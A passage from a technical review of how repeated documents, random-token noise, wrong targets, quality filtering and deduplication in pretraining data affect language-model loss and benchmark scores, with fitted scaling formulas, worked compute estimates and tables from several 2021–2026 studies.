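Measuring the harm from repetition in lost parameters is awkward because developers budget compute. The fixed training length also gave the 800-million-parameter model 125 tokens per parameter, whereas a common later rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is 20. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the experiment with budgets based on that rule in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*.

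The experiments used six model sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, trained on FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. Training lengths ranged from a quarter to four times the standard 20 tokens per parameter, but the largest model was trained only at the standard length. One tenth of the tokens came from a pool of whole documents, each shown R times, with the copies shuffled into the rest of the text and R as high as 20,000. Within each series, only R varied, while the model, number of tokens and compute stayed the same.

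The loss peaked at an intermediate R in every series, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than in a clean run (median 3.1%). It fell only partway back at high R, which makes sense because even harmless repeats take up a tenth of the tokens.

A 3% rise in loss sounds small, but it corresponds to a lot of compute. Chudnovsky and colleagues estimate compute in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, as C = 6NT for a model of N parameters trained on T tokens. With T = 20N, the 344-million-parameter model needs 1.42 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They fitted a curve to the six clean runs of standard length:

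L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ · C^(−0.317)

The first number is a floor that no amount of compute gets below. For the 344-million-parameter model, the second term is 0.564, which gives a clean loss of 2.93 nats. At the worst R, the loss was about 3.00 nats, or 0.64 above the floor. The next step is to find how much compute a clean run would need to reach the same loss:

C* = (6.647 × 10⁵ / 0.64)^(1/0.317) ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs

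That is 67% of the compute the run used. The compute-equivalent loss (CEL) is the remainder, 0.33. The table below gives the CEL at the worst R for each size. The loss figures come from the fitted curve, so they may differ slightly from those of the individual runs.

| Parameters | Clean loss (nats) | Rise at the worst R (nats) | CEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 4.81 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 48 million | 4.33 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
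| 63 million | 4.02 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 93 million | 3.66 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 153 million | 3.31 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 344 million | 2.93 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

If the repeats had taught the model nothing but done no other harm, the result would have been the same as training on 90% of the tokens, a CEL of about 0.10. The other 0.09 to 0.23 comes from damage to what the model learned from the rest of the text.

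The third and fourth columns move in opposite directions. Larger models lose less in nats, but the loss curve flattens as compute grows, so each hundredth of a nat takes more compute to recover. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found the same decline in nats in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter and drew half of those tokens from a subset shown eight times. On Common Crawl text, the extra loss from repetition was a third smaller at 1.2 billion parameters than at 45 million. Repetition therefore wastes more compute in larger models mainly because they need so much more compute to reduce their loss further.

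The CEL figures are less certain than the peak. Near the floor, a 1% error in a model's distance from it changes the compute estimate by about 3%. The curve misses some of the clean runs by up to 0.015 nats, and an error of that size would put the largest model's CEL anywhere from 0.28 to 0.38. The curve also puts that model closest to the floor, so its CEL of 0.33 is the least certain of the six figures, although Chudnovsky and colleagues write that the smaller models are closer and so less certain. They also trained only one model per setting, which is probably a minor problem, since Chai and Xiong found that two independent runs of a 59-million-parameter model differed by only about 0.1%.

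### Why the damage peaks in the middle

Chudnovsky and colleagues argue that the peak isn't specific to language models, because linear regression has one too. Suppose a program predicts house prices from features such as floor area, but prices also depend on the view, which isn't in the data. Across fifty different houses, the effects of good and bad views roughly cancel out. If one house with a good view appears fifty times, the program attributes its high price to that house's recorded features and then misprices other houses.

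In their version, the learner fits m visible features to n unique examples and d further examples that each appear r times. The hidden features cause some error that no learner could avoid. The extra error on new examples, as a fraction of the unavoidable error, is

tr[(C_u + rC_d)⁻¹ (C_u + r²C_d)(C_u + rC_d)⁻¹]

C_u and C_d are matrices that summarise the visible features of the unique and the repeated examples, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. An example that appears r times has r times the weight in the fit. Because its copies share one hidden error, the variance grows as r², whereas it would grow in proportion to r if their errors were independent.

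This example applies the formula to 100 visible features, 9,000 unique examples and 1,000 rows of repeats, which again make up a tenth of the data. The values are approximate.

| Repeats of each example (r) | Distinct repeated examples (d) | Extra error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no repetition) | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 100 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.9% |

At 10 repeats, each example has too little weight to distort the fit much. At 1,000 repeats, a single example dominates, but it can distort the fit in only one of 100 directions. At 100 repeats, ten examples each have enough weight to distort the fit in a different direction.

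This account may fit the 2026 peak better than the idea that memorising fills up the model. The pool that hurt the 344-million-parameter model most held only about 4.5 million tokens. At 4.2 bits per token, storing it takes about 19 million bits, which is roughly 6% of the model's capacity if each parameter holds 1 bit. The model therefore got worse even though it had plenty of room to store the pool.

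But the regression wrongly predicts where the peak falls. In the example above, the worst r is close to n/m, or 90. If language models behaved the same way, longer training would move the peak to a higher R, and increasing the size of the model and its data together would leave the peak in place. In the actual runs, training length barely moved the peak, and the worst R fell steeply as models grew. Chudnovsky and colleagues report that the worst pool size grows with the number of features in their simulations, as it does with model size in their language models. But they fixed r and varied the pool size in the simulations, whereas the language-model runs fixed the share of repeated tokens.

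### Extrapolating to larger models

The worst R fell from about 1,400 for the 34-million-parameter model to about 155 for the 344-million-parameter one. Chudnovsky and colleagues fit this trend with

R_peak = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ · N^(−0.96)

The formula gives 66 repeats at 800 million parameters. Hernandez and colleagues found the peak near 100 at that size, with a different corpus and six times as many tokens per parameter, so the formula is reasonably accurate a little beyond its range. It gives about 6 repeats at 10 billion parameters, 1 near 62 billion, and 0.9 at 70 billion. A document can't appear 0.9 times in a pool of repeated documents, so the formula has no meaning at that size.

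The law was bound to break down at some model size, because the tokens set aside for repeats grow in proportion to the model while the worst pool grows almost with the square of the model's size, and so eventually exceeds them. Chudnovsky and colleagues acknowledge this and say that for very large models the law only indicates that memorisation capacity grows faster than compute. That claim is still too strong, because in their own fit the worst pool grows as C^0.93, which is slightly slower than compute, although faster than the number of training tokens.

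The formula is also doubtful well below 62 billion parameters. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted the size of the worst pool separately, and that fit implies about 10 repeats at 10 billion parameters and breaks down near 160 billion. The two fits differ because the grid is uneven, with no run of the longest duration at 153 million parameters. The 2022 study's results differ more. It found that both edges of the damaging range fell roughly with the square root of model size, which puts the range for a 10-billion-parameter model at about 11 to 510 repeats. Nobody has measured the worst repeat count for a model that large, and these fits put it anywhere from a handful to a few hundred.

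### Repeating a whole corpus

Developers can show a model its entire corpus several times with little harm to its performance, even though six repeats of a small pool could be the worst case for a large model. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) showed this with about 400 training runs in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model on 178 billion tokens of unique text, and a second model of the same size on 44 billion tokens shown four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher, although three quarters of its tokens were repeats.

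They describe the value of repeated text with a formula for effective data. A corpus of U tokens shown once and then k more times is worth

U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−k/15))]

unique tokens. After three extra passes, the bracket is 3.72, so the repeated tokens are worth about 91% as much as new ones. Beyond about 16 passes in total, further repetition adds very little.

The contrast with the peak is partly a matter of units, because a small rise in loss can correspond to a noticeable waste of compute. On the curve that Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted, a 0.5% rise in loss for the 344-million-parameter model corresponds to wasting about 8% of its compute. That is modest given that the developer has to find only a quarter as much text, whereas the worst pool wasted a third of the compute and reduced the text needed by only a tenth.

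Most of the difference comes from concentration. Muennighoff and colleagues always repeated the entire corpus, never a part of it, so each document appeared four times and the pool was enormous. Chai and Xiong offer a way to compare the two designs. Across 113 runs that repeated a whole corpus, the extra loss followed a single quantity,

z = (R − 1) × N / U

where N counts all parameters and U is the number of unique tokens. Four passes at 20 tokens per parameter give a z of 0.6 and an extra loss of about 1%. The same quantity for the worst pool in the 344-million-parameter model, counting only the tokens in the pool, is about 12,000. Their formula can't predict the damage at such a value, because the cost of repeating a small subset rises more slowly with z and eventually turns down. But it does show how far apart the two experiments are.

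Another experiment tested whether concentrating the repetition in less text affects the loss. In one setting, half of the training tokens came from a subset shown twice. In the other, a third came from a smaller subset shown four times. Both settings had the same number of distinct tokens and the same number of extra copies. The loss was higher with the more concentrated repetition in all 18 comparisons, by about 0.4% on average.

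Uniform repetition becomes harmful too if it goes on long enough. The effective-data formula can't represent this, because it never gives a repeated run a worse loss than a single pass over the same text. Chai and Xiong found that 21 of 80 repeated runs did worse than a single pass. When they trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed close to 4 on Common Crawl text.

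Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for repetition to the usual formula for loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of extra passes times the ratio of parameters to unique tokens, which equals z. The penalty also depends on weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so discourages memorising. They found that raising weight decay from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty by about 70%. Chudnovsky and colleagues used 0.01, and Chai and Xiong used none, so a developer with stronger weight decay might see less damage than either study measured.

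### Choosing how often each document appears

A developer may also repeat text on purpose because it is better than the other text available. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared RefinedWeb-style filtered text with DCLM-baseline, which keeps only the 10% of those documents that a quality classifier rates highest. For the same total number of tokens, ten passes over the smaller set gave better results than one pass over the larger one, provided that weight decay was raised.

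Repetition still lowered scores in these runs. A model with 12.6 billion parameters, trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-baseline, averaged 0.550 on 22 benchmarks when every token came from a single pass. With ten passes over a tenth as much text, it scored 0.489 at the default weight decay and 0.523 at twice that. The gain from better text was larger than this loss. Fang and colleagues caution that when unique data is much scarcer than compute, a few passes over the larger set would probably work better.

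Their other experiments varied how often individual documents appeared. DCLM-baseline contains many near-copies because its makers deduplicated it in separate pieces. Fang and colleagues reduced its 3.8 trillion tokens to 138 billion in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each result. The scores are percentages.

| Selection method | Average of 22 benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
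| Whole groups of near-copies, preserving the corpus's natural duplication | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| One copy of every document, then a random sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Random sample of the corpus with its duplicates | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy each of the best documents | 46.1 | 46.0 |
| Up to four copies, more for better documents | 46.0 | 44.2 |

The first and third methods both favour documents with many copies, but the first keeps all the copies, while the third takes a random sample so small that it rarely includes two copies of the same document. Keeping the natural repetition lowered the score by ten points on average. The second and third methods both leave few repeats, but the third scored higher, which suggests that pages with many copies on the web tend to be better. So the number of copies is useful for choosing documents, even though training on all the copies is harmful.

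Fang and colleagues then tested a case where unique text was scarce, using a 280-billion-token pool that kept its natural duplicates. Showing each unique document about three times raised the average from 34.1 to 40.4. Showing better documents up to five times and worse ones less often raised it to 41.2. Both versions still repeated a lot of text, but more evenly than the web does. The result is consistent with the peak, because spreading repeats evenly keeps documents below the high counts that did the most damage in the controlled experiments.

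Duplicates also become more common as a corpus grows. A version of DCLM-baseline built from a small part of the crawl contained 33% near-copies, and one built from twenty times as many files contained 83%. A developer who tests a cleaning recipe on a small sample will therefore underestimate how much repetition the full corpus contains.

### From controlled repeats to web duplicates

The CEL of 0.33 is the worst case for its setting, because Chudnovsky and colleagues gave every repeated document the same R and reported the result for the most damaging value. In a real corpus, some passages occur twice and others a million times, so only some fall near that value. The share of repeated tokens is realistic, since lines with more than 20 copies made up 11.1% of the text in the Tencent team's count. But most of those lines were boilerplate, whereas the experiments repeated entire documents.

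The models were also small, even smaller than their parameter counts suggest. Half of the parameters in the 344-million-parameter model are in the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, and the 34-million-parameter model has fewer than 5 million outside those tables. Leading models are hundreds of times larger, and the fits for R disagree, so it is unclear how the damage carries over to them.

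Counting only exact copies may understate the problem for capable models. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 English documents and compared how training on each one, and on an altered version such as a French or Chinese translation, would change a model's parameters. In weak models, the changes depended mostly on surface features such as the language. In stronger models, a document and its translation produced clearly more similar changes than two unrelated English documents did. If that holds at larger scale, a rewritten news story could act as a repeat in a large model even though MinHash would not flag it as a duplicate.

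Loss on held-out text is also an indirect measure of what a model knows, and in the biography experiments repetitive junk did not change the number of stored facts. The MMLU scores from Fang and colleagues measure knowledge more directly. Natural duplication lowered the score to 25.1%, about chance for four-option questions. Keeping one copy of each document and then sampling at random scored only slightly higher, at 28.5%, so much of the gap to 42.2% may reflect which pages the model saw. None of these studies planted known facts in the unique text and counted how many the model still recalled at the worst repeat count.

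## The case that language models tolerate most noise

Language models trained on data that is one-fifth gibberish can predict ordinary text almost as well as models trained on clean data. This result is the main support for a third view of web noise, that random text does little harm beyond using compute. The experiments are convincing for random strings, but they cover other kinds of noise less well, and most of them measured loss instead of knowledge.

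### A corpus that is one-fifth gibberish

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, started from OpenWebText, about 8 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and treated this filtered collection as free of noise. They then added sequences of random tokens until these made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. The random tokens stood for pages that a crawler had decoded wrongly or that nobody maintained. The researchers made about 100 tokens more frequent than the rest, to resemble a pattern they had found in garbled web pages.

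They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on each mixture for 300,000 steps and measured its loss on clean text. The loss was 0.2% higher with 5% noise than with clean training data, and about 1% higher with 20% noise. A model with 774 million parameters had a loss of 2.83 after 100,000 steps with 5% noise, compared with 2.82 without noise. On text from arXiv and Wikipedia, the models trained with noise had a lower loss than the one trained on clean data.

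Loss responds weakly to any change in the amount of training, which may be why Ru and colleagues found an effect they call disproportionately small. On the curve that Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted, cutting a 344-million-parameter model's compute by 5% would raise its loss by 0.3%, and cutting it by 20% would raise its loss by 1.4%. The comparison is rough because that curve comes from a different corpus and much shorter training, but it suggests that the random text did about as much harm as leaving out the same number of tokens. Repeated documents did much more harm, wasting up to three times their share of the compute at the worst repeat count.

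### Why random text does little harm

Once the first few tokens of a page show that it is gibberish, all 50,256 tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely to come next. The best prediction then has a loss of ln 50,256, or 10.8 nats per token. Such pages raise the average training loss by a roughly constant amount but do not directly affect the loss on clean text.

The model could predict the random strings better than chance only by memorising them, and there were far too many to memorise. At 5% noise, the corpus contained about 420 million random tokens. Each carries up to 15.6 bits, so together they carry up to about 6.5 billion bits. A model of 124 million parameters can store about 250 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. Even after more than twenty passes through the corpus, the loss on the random text had fallen very slowly.

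Random text also has little effect on the parameters. At each position, training raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of the others in proportion to their predicted probabilities. On random text, one example raises the score of "river" and the next raises the score of "invoice". If the model already predicts all tokens equally, these changes average out to zero. On clean text, many examples change the parameters in similar ways, for instance by raising the score of "York" after "New". Suppose a batch holds 800 clean examples and 200 random ones, all with gradients of the same size. If the clean gradients all pointed the same way, their sum would be 800 times the size of one gradient. The random gradients point in unrelated directions, so their sum would be only about √200, or 14, times that size.

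In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2026) measured how closely the gradients of different examples align in an untrained GPT-2 model. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the average similarity was 0.52 between two clean examples and 0.001 between two corrupted ones. When a quarter of the data was corrupted, doubling the batch from 4 to 8 examples nearly doubled the combined clean gradient, from 6.13 to 11.37, while the combined corrupted gradient grew from 0.84 to 1.36.

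The similarity of 0.52 is probably an overestimate for most of training. An untrained model first learns which tokens are common, and it can learn this from every page. What it learns later is more specific, and an obscure fact may appear on only a handful of pages. Averaging over a batch protects information that many documents share, so it protects rare facts the least.

Ru and colleagues also give a formal argument. They assume that clean and random text never share a context, so the loss on the mixture is the weighted average of the two losses. Let α be the share of noise, and let p_c and p_n be the typical probabilities that a model trained on clean data gives to the correct token in clean and in random text. (Each is e to the power of minus the loss.) Suppose that fitting the noise lowers p_c by a small amount ε and raises p_n by ε/k. For small ε, this lowers the total loss only if

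α × p_c > (1 − α) × k × p_n

With a clean loss of 2.9 and a noise loss of 10.8, p_c is 0.055 and p_n is 0.00002. Fitting the noise then lowers the loss on the mixture only if k is below about 140 at 5% noise, or below about 670 at 20% noise. Above these thresholds, the best parameters for the mixture are the same as for clean text alone.

The argument depends on k being large. Ru and colleagues estimated k during training and found it far above 1, but the proof does not guarantee that it exceeds the threshold. They also acknowledge that the argument concerns the best possible parameters, which training may not reach. The argument did correctly predict that loss on clean text would be lower when they made the noise easier to predict, by drawing it from a narrow range of tokens, than when they used the same amount of uniform noise.

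### Wrong targets in good text

Peng and Jin tested a different kind of noise, replacing some of the tokens the model was supposed to predict with random ones but leaving the text it reads intact. After "The capital of France is", for example, the target might be "gravel" instead of "Paris". They trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on OpenWebText, and trained the noisier ones longer so that every model saw the same number of correct targets. With half of the targets random, the loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59.

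They describe this 25% increase as modest, but it is far more than the 1% that Ru and colleagues found with 20% noise. Most of the increase would be expected even from a model that had learned the language perfectly. If half of the targets are random, the best prediction gives the true next token about half of its usual probability, which adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss. In general, a share e of random targets adds about −ln(1 − e). The table compares this estimate with a second set of runs, in which the total amount of training was fixed and noise replaced correct targets.

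| Random targets | Loss on clean text | Rise | Rise expected from arithmetic alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.87 | | |
| 9% | 2.98 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 23% | 3.16 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 33% | 3.35 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 3.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Between 84% and 88% of the rise occurs because the model has correctly learned to expect random targets, which the clean test text doesn't contain. The rest is 0.02 to 0.09 nats, and part of that must come from seeing fewer correct targets. This makes the case for tolerance stronger than Peng and Jin's own figures suggest.

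The two studies differ so much because a model could recognise the noise from context in only one of them. Ru and colleagues put the random tokens in separate sequences, so a model could identify them and predict normally elsewhere. In Peng and Jin's experiment, nothing in the context indicated which targets were wrong, so the model had to lower its confidence everywhere. A web page full of hashes resembles the first case. A stray wrong character in a good paragraph is closer to the second, although on a real page the model would also read the wrong character as context for what follows.

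### Where tolerance breaks down

Averaging works only if the batch is large enough. When Peng and Jin added one random target for every two correct ones, training did not converge at the normal batch size of about 490,000 tokens, so they had to double it. With equal numbers of random and correct targets, they needed a batch twelve times the normal size. Ru and colleagues did not see this failure at 20% noise, but *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), which covers models of up to 5.2 billion parameters, disputes the claim that random text does not harm training stability.

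Errors that always take the same form don't cancel out. Peng and Jin showed this with image classifiers. When they gave half of the training images a random wrong label, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set was 85.4%. When they gave all the mislabelled images in a class the same wrong label, accuracy fell to 40.7%.

Peng and Jin also trained translation and summarisation models on targets written by a half-trained model, whose mistakes were more like those in real text. With half of the targets replaced, the loss rose by 31.5% for translation and 17.9% for summarisation. They attribute the difference to the length of the input, since a long article restricts the possible summaries more than one sentence restricts its translation. The two tasks differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

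Much of the noise on the web is systematic. A program that turns "é" into "Ã©" does so every time, and an extraction tool that drops table cells may do so on millions of pages. The gradients from such errors point in similar directions, so a model learns the errors instead of averaging them out. Boilerplate is even more consistent. Models may still tolerate these kinds of noise because text that is easy to learn takes up little capacity, as in the experiments with repetitive junk biographies. Experiments with random tokens provide no evidence for that argument.

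### When loss and task scores disagree

Ru and colleagues warn against relying on loss alone. They froze each trained model and fitted a small classifier to its internal representations for four tasks, three on sentiment and one on the topic of a newsgroup post. The table shows the average accuracy for a linear classifier and for a two-layer network. The last row is for the model trained with 5% noise drawn from a narrow range of tokens, which had a lower loss on clean text than the model trained with 5% uniform noise.

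| Noise in training | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| 1% random | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| 5% random | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| 20% random | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| 5% narrow-range | 69.8% | 71.1% |

The drop in the last row is their basis for warning that noise can harm task scores even when the loss barely changes, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one model and disappears with the two-layer network. Ordinary random noise had no visible effect at any level. Their proposed remedy, an extra term in the classifier's training objective, raised the linear score of the narrow-range model by 0.9 points, but also raised the clean model's score by 0.7. None of the four tasks requires much factual knowledge.

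Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give better evidence that loss and scores can diverge. They studied classifier-based filtering, in which a developer trains a classifier to tell a small, trusted reference set from ordinary web pages and keeps the pages it rates most like the reference set. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, with several reference sets in turn and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results. Even the strictest filter left enough text to train without repetition.

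Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. If the filter worked by finding pages like the reference set, the models should also have become better at predicting that set. But for most reference sets, the models' loss on the set fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter. For two of them, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter.

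This happens because the classifier scores a page by how much more common its type is in the reference set than on the web. Suppose that casual discussion makes up 3% of both, while clear scientific explanations make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. Discussion is equally common in both, so it scores 0.5, while explanations are ten times as common in the reference set and score 0.91. A strict filter keeps only the explanations, although the reference set contains three times as much discussion. The model then gets worse at predicting discussion, and its average loss on the reference set rises.

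The researchers confirmed this by sorting one reference set into ten groups by score. As the filter became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring group and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring group. They also tried a method that picks web pages to match the reference set as a whole. With a general-purpose reference set, this method gave a lower loss on the set than the classifier did, but also lower task accuracy.

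Another experiment used the top 20% of the web corpus as a new, much larger reference set for selecting the best 1% of the corpus. A model trained on that 1% scored 53.8%, against 50.1% for one trained on the reference set itself. The paper presents this as evidence that filtering can beat training directly on high-quality text. But the reference set was also filtered web text, so the comparison may mostly show that keeping 1% works better than keeping 20%.

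Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad pages. However, they also conclude from a further test that the classifier's quality levels reflect style and subject more than cleanliness. They reasoned that a model trained on a truly cleaner dataset should predict even the dirtier dataset better than a model trained on the dirtier one. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling the tokens in some documents, except when the training data contained no shuffled documents. It did not hold for the classifier's quality levels.

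Gains from filtering are poor evidence of how much noise harms a model, since some of the gain probably comes from choosing pages that resemble the test. But the same study weakens the case for tolerance, because a small change in loss does not guarantee a small change in what the model can do.

### Training models to resist noise

Another approach is to prepare the model for the noise that remains after filtering. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) briefly trained models on artificial sequences before training them on web text. They argue that filters can't remove all noise without discarding rare but useful pages, and that exhaustive cleaning takes too much computing at web scale.

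The sequences came from 1,000 small, untrained recurrent networks with random parameters. Recurrent networks are an older type of model that carries a running summary from one token to the next. Their output here looks like gibberish, but it has a pattern to learn because each token depends on earlier ones. Guo and colleagues then trained the language models on C4, a cleaned web corpus, after replacing a share of the sequences with uniformly random tokens.

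For a model with 1 billion parameters, the warm-up took 65 million tokens, about 4% of the 1.6 billion tokens of web training. With 15% noise, the warmed-up model reached the ordinary model's final loss after 49% fewer web tokens. The models were also tested on LAMBADA, which measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage when that word can be guessed only from the wider context. The scores below are perplexities, roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between, so lower is better.

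| Random sequences in training | No warm-up | Warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 113.7 | 76.5 |
| 5% | 130.0 | 83.1 |
| 10% | 141.8 | 86.6 |
| 15% | 159.7 | 94.2 |

Adding 15% noise raised perplexity by 40% without the warm-up and by 23% with it, so the warm-up made the model more resistant. But it also cut perplexity by a third with no noise, so most of the benefit is a general head start. That probably matters most early in training, and these models were trained on only 1.6 tokens per parameter instead of the standard 20. Guo and colleagues list the short training and small models as limitations. The warm-up also helped on real web noise. After they used another model to split FineWeb into cleaner and noisier parts, the warm-up lowered the loss on both, and by more on the noisier part.

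To find out why, they measured the share of attention the models paid to earlier random tokens when processing later ones. In ordinary models, this share grew during training, which they interpret as the model trying to learn patterns in the noise. In warmed-up models, it started higher but dropped below the ordinary level within the first 2,000 steps and stayed there. The effect was strongest in the later layers. Warm-up sequences that preserved only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples gave almost no benefit, so the benefit must have come from longer patterns.

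The 40% rise in perplexity on LAMBADA is a rise of 0.34 nats in loss on the words that are hardest to predict. Ru and colleagues used more noise and found a rise of about 1% in average loss. The difference could come from the short training or the harder test, but it shows that an average over all tokens can miss a large effect on some of them.

### Measuring knowledge as well as loss

A model could forget many rare facts without a noticeable change in its average loss. Suppose that one token in a thousand completes a rare fact, and that noise makes the model forget a quarter of these facts, raising its loss on the tokens that complete the forgotten facts from 0.5 to 6 nats. The average loss rises by 0.001 × 0.25 × 5.5, or about 0.0014 nats, which is 0.05% of a loss of 2.9. This is a quarter of the effect that Ru and colleagues measured at 5% noise, and less than the 0.1% difference that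 Chai and Xiong found between two runs of the same recipe.

Counting how many planted facts a model recalls would show whether noise that leaves its loss on clean text unchanged also leaves its knowledge intact. If recall of rare facts falls while loss stays flat, models tolerate noise only in their average predictions. The capacity argument needs the same test.

None of the four studies did this. Random strings would probably reduce recall by less than the junk biographies did, because they are easier to tell from useful text.

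## Does removing duplicates improve the trained model?

Most developers remove duplicates because they believe this produces better models, but experiments on real corpora have found effects ranging from gains of several points to a small loss. Much of this variation arises because deduplication changes which pages a model sees as well as how often it sees them, and because many experiments train on too little of a corpus for the model to see the same page more than once or twice.

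### The first measurements

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched four collections for duplicates: C4 (360 million web documents), RealNews (31 million news articles), LM1B (30 million single sentences of news commentary) and the English Wikipedia. They used MinHash, with a check of edit distance, to find near-identical documents, and a suffix array to find passages of 50 tokens or more that occurred word for word in several documents.

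| Corpus | Documents with a near-copy | Tokens inside a repeated passage |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| RealNews | 13.6% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Wikipedia | 0.4% | 2.8% |

The original deduplication of C4 and RealNews missed pages that differed by a few words. C4 still contained one group of 250,933 near-copies and 61,036 copies of a 61-word sentence about wedding designs. Computer programs generated much of the near-duplicate text in C4, such as flight advertisements that differed only in cities and dates.

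Lee and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of three versions of C4: the original, one without near-copies and one without repeated passages. Each model made about two passes through its version. On held-out C4 pages that had no copies in the training data, the three models performed about equally well. On Wikipedia text, removing repeated passages lowered perplexity by almost 3 points, although the model trained without them had seen fewer tokens. The improvement is probably real, because three runs of a 110-million-parameter model with different random seeds varied by only about 1 point. However, the researchers trained each large model only once.

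Removing duplicates had a much larger effect on copying. Each model generated 100,000 texts with no prompt. After one pass through the data, 1.9% of the tokens generated by the model trained on the original C4 belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the training data, compared with 0.14% to 0.19% for the two models trained on deduplicated versions.

Lee and colleagues did not test their models on benchmarks, and held-out loss can mislead when the held-out pages have copies in the training set, because a model that has memorised them looks better than it is. They found this effect in an existing model, Transformer-XL. Its perplexity on LM1B was 10.1 for sentences with a near-copy in the training data and 23.6 for the rest. The same bias may explain a result from Muennighoff and colleagues, who deduplicated C4 further and trained models of 146 million parameters on 100 million tokens of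 it. The loss was higher than without the extra deduplication, but they measured it on ordinary C4 pages, which contain duplicates.

### Pythia, with and without duplicates

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used benchmarks to compare models trained on the Pile with models trained on a version without near-copies. Each set had eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Deduplication with a strict MinHash threshold of 0.87 cut the Pile from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion. Every model trained on about 300 billion tokens, so those in the second set went through the deduplicated corpus about one and a half times.

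They concluded that deduplication had no clear benefit, and noted that *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the report on an earlier model trained on the Pile, had reached the same conclusion. The table below shows their published scores on five of the eight tests, averaged over the eight model sizes. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Test | Average gain from deduplication (points) | Sizes at which the deduplicated model scored higher |
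|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | +0.9 | 8 of 8 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | +0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | +0.2 | 6 of 8 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | −0.7 | 2 of 8 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | −1.2 | 2 of 8, with 4 ties |

The five gains average out to zero. WSC is the least reliable, since its standard errors are about 5 points, which implies only a hundred or so questions. The gain on LAMBADA is small but consistent. It averaged 1.6 points after 93,000 training steps, just before the deduplicated models began their second pass through the data. The missing word in LAMBADA has often appeared earlier in the passage, so copying from context helps, and repeated data damaged that ability most in the experiments by Hernandez and colleagues.

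Biderman and colleagues offer two explanations for why deduplication had no general benefit. The Pile deliberately repeats some of its subsets, which may not do the harm that accidental duplicates do. Or deduplication may have helped in other studies mainly because their data was worse. Deduplicating the Pile also changed its mix of sources, so the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of removing copies.

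### Removing pages and removing lines

Wang and colleagues, the Tencent team that counted the repeated lines in FineWeb-Edu, also trained models on it. They used a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which only about 3 billion process each token, according to the model's name. Each run took 36,000 steps of 8.192 million tokens, or 294.9 billion tokens in total, and the runs differed only in how they had deduplicated the corpus. The average in the table covers eight tests, three of which have their own columns: Natural Questions (factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU.

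| Version of FineWeb-Edu | Tokens in corpus | Natural Questions | GSM8K | MMLU | Average of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 6.28 trillion | 25.9 | 32.2 | 58.7 | 51.89 |
| Document-level MinHash | 1.01 trillion | 27.7 | 29.7 | 57.7 | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each repeated piece | 800 billion | 24.3 | 34.4 | 60.2 | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then sharded exact-substring removal | 937 billion | 28.7 | 33.5 | 60.0 | 52.79 |
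| MinHash, then a copy budget | 905 billion | 28.1 | 33.5 | 59.4 | 52.90 |
| Copy budget without MinHash | not given | 27.0 | 36.2 | 60.8 | 52.92 |

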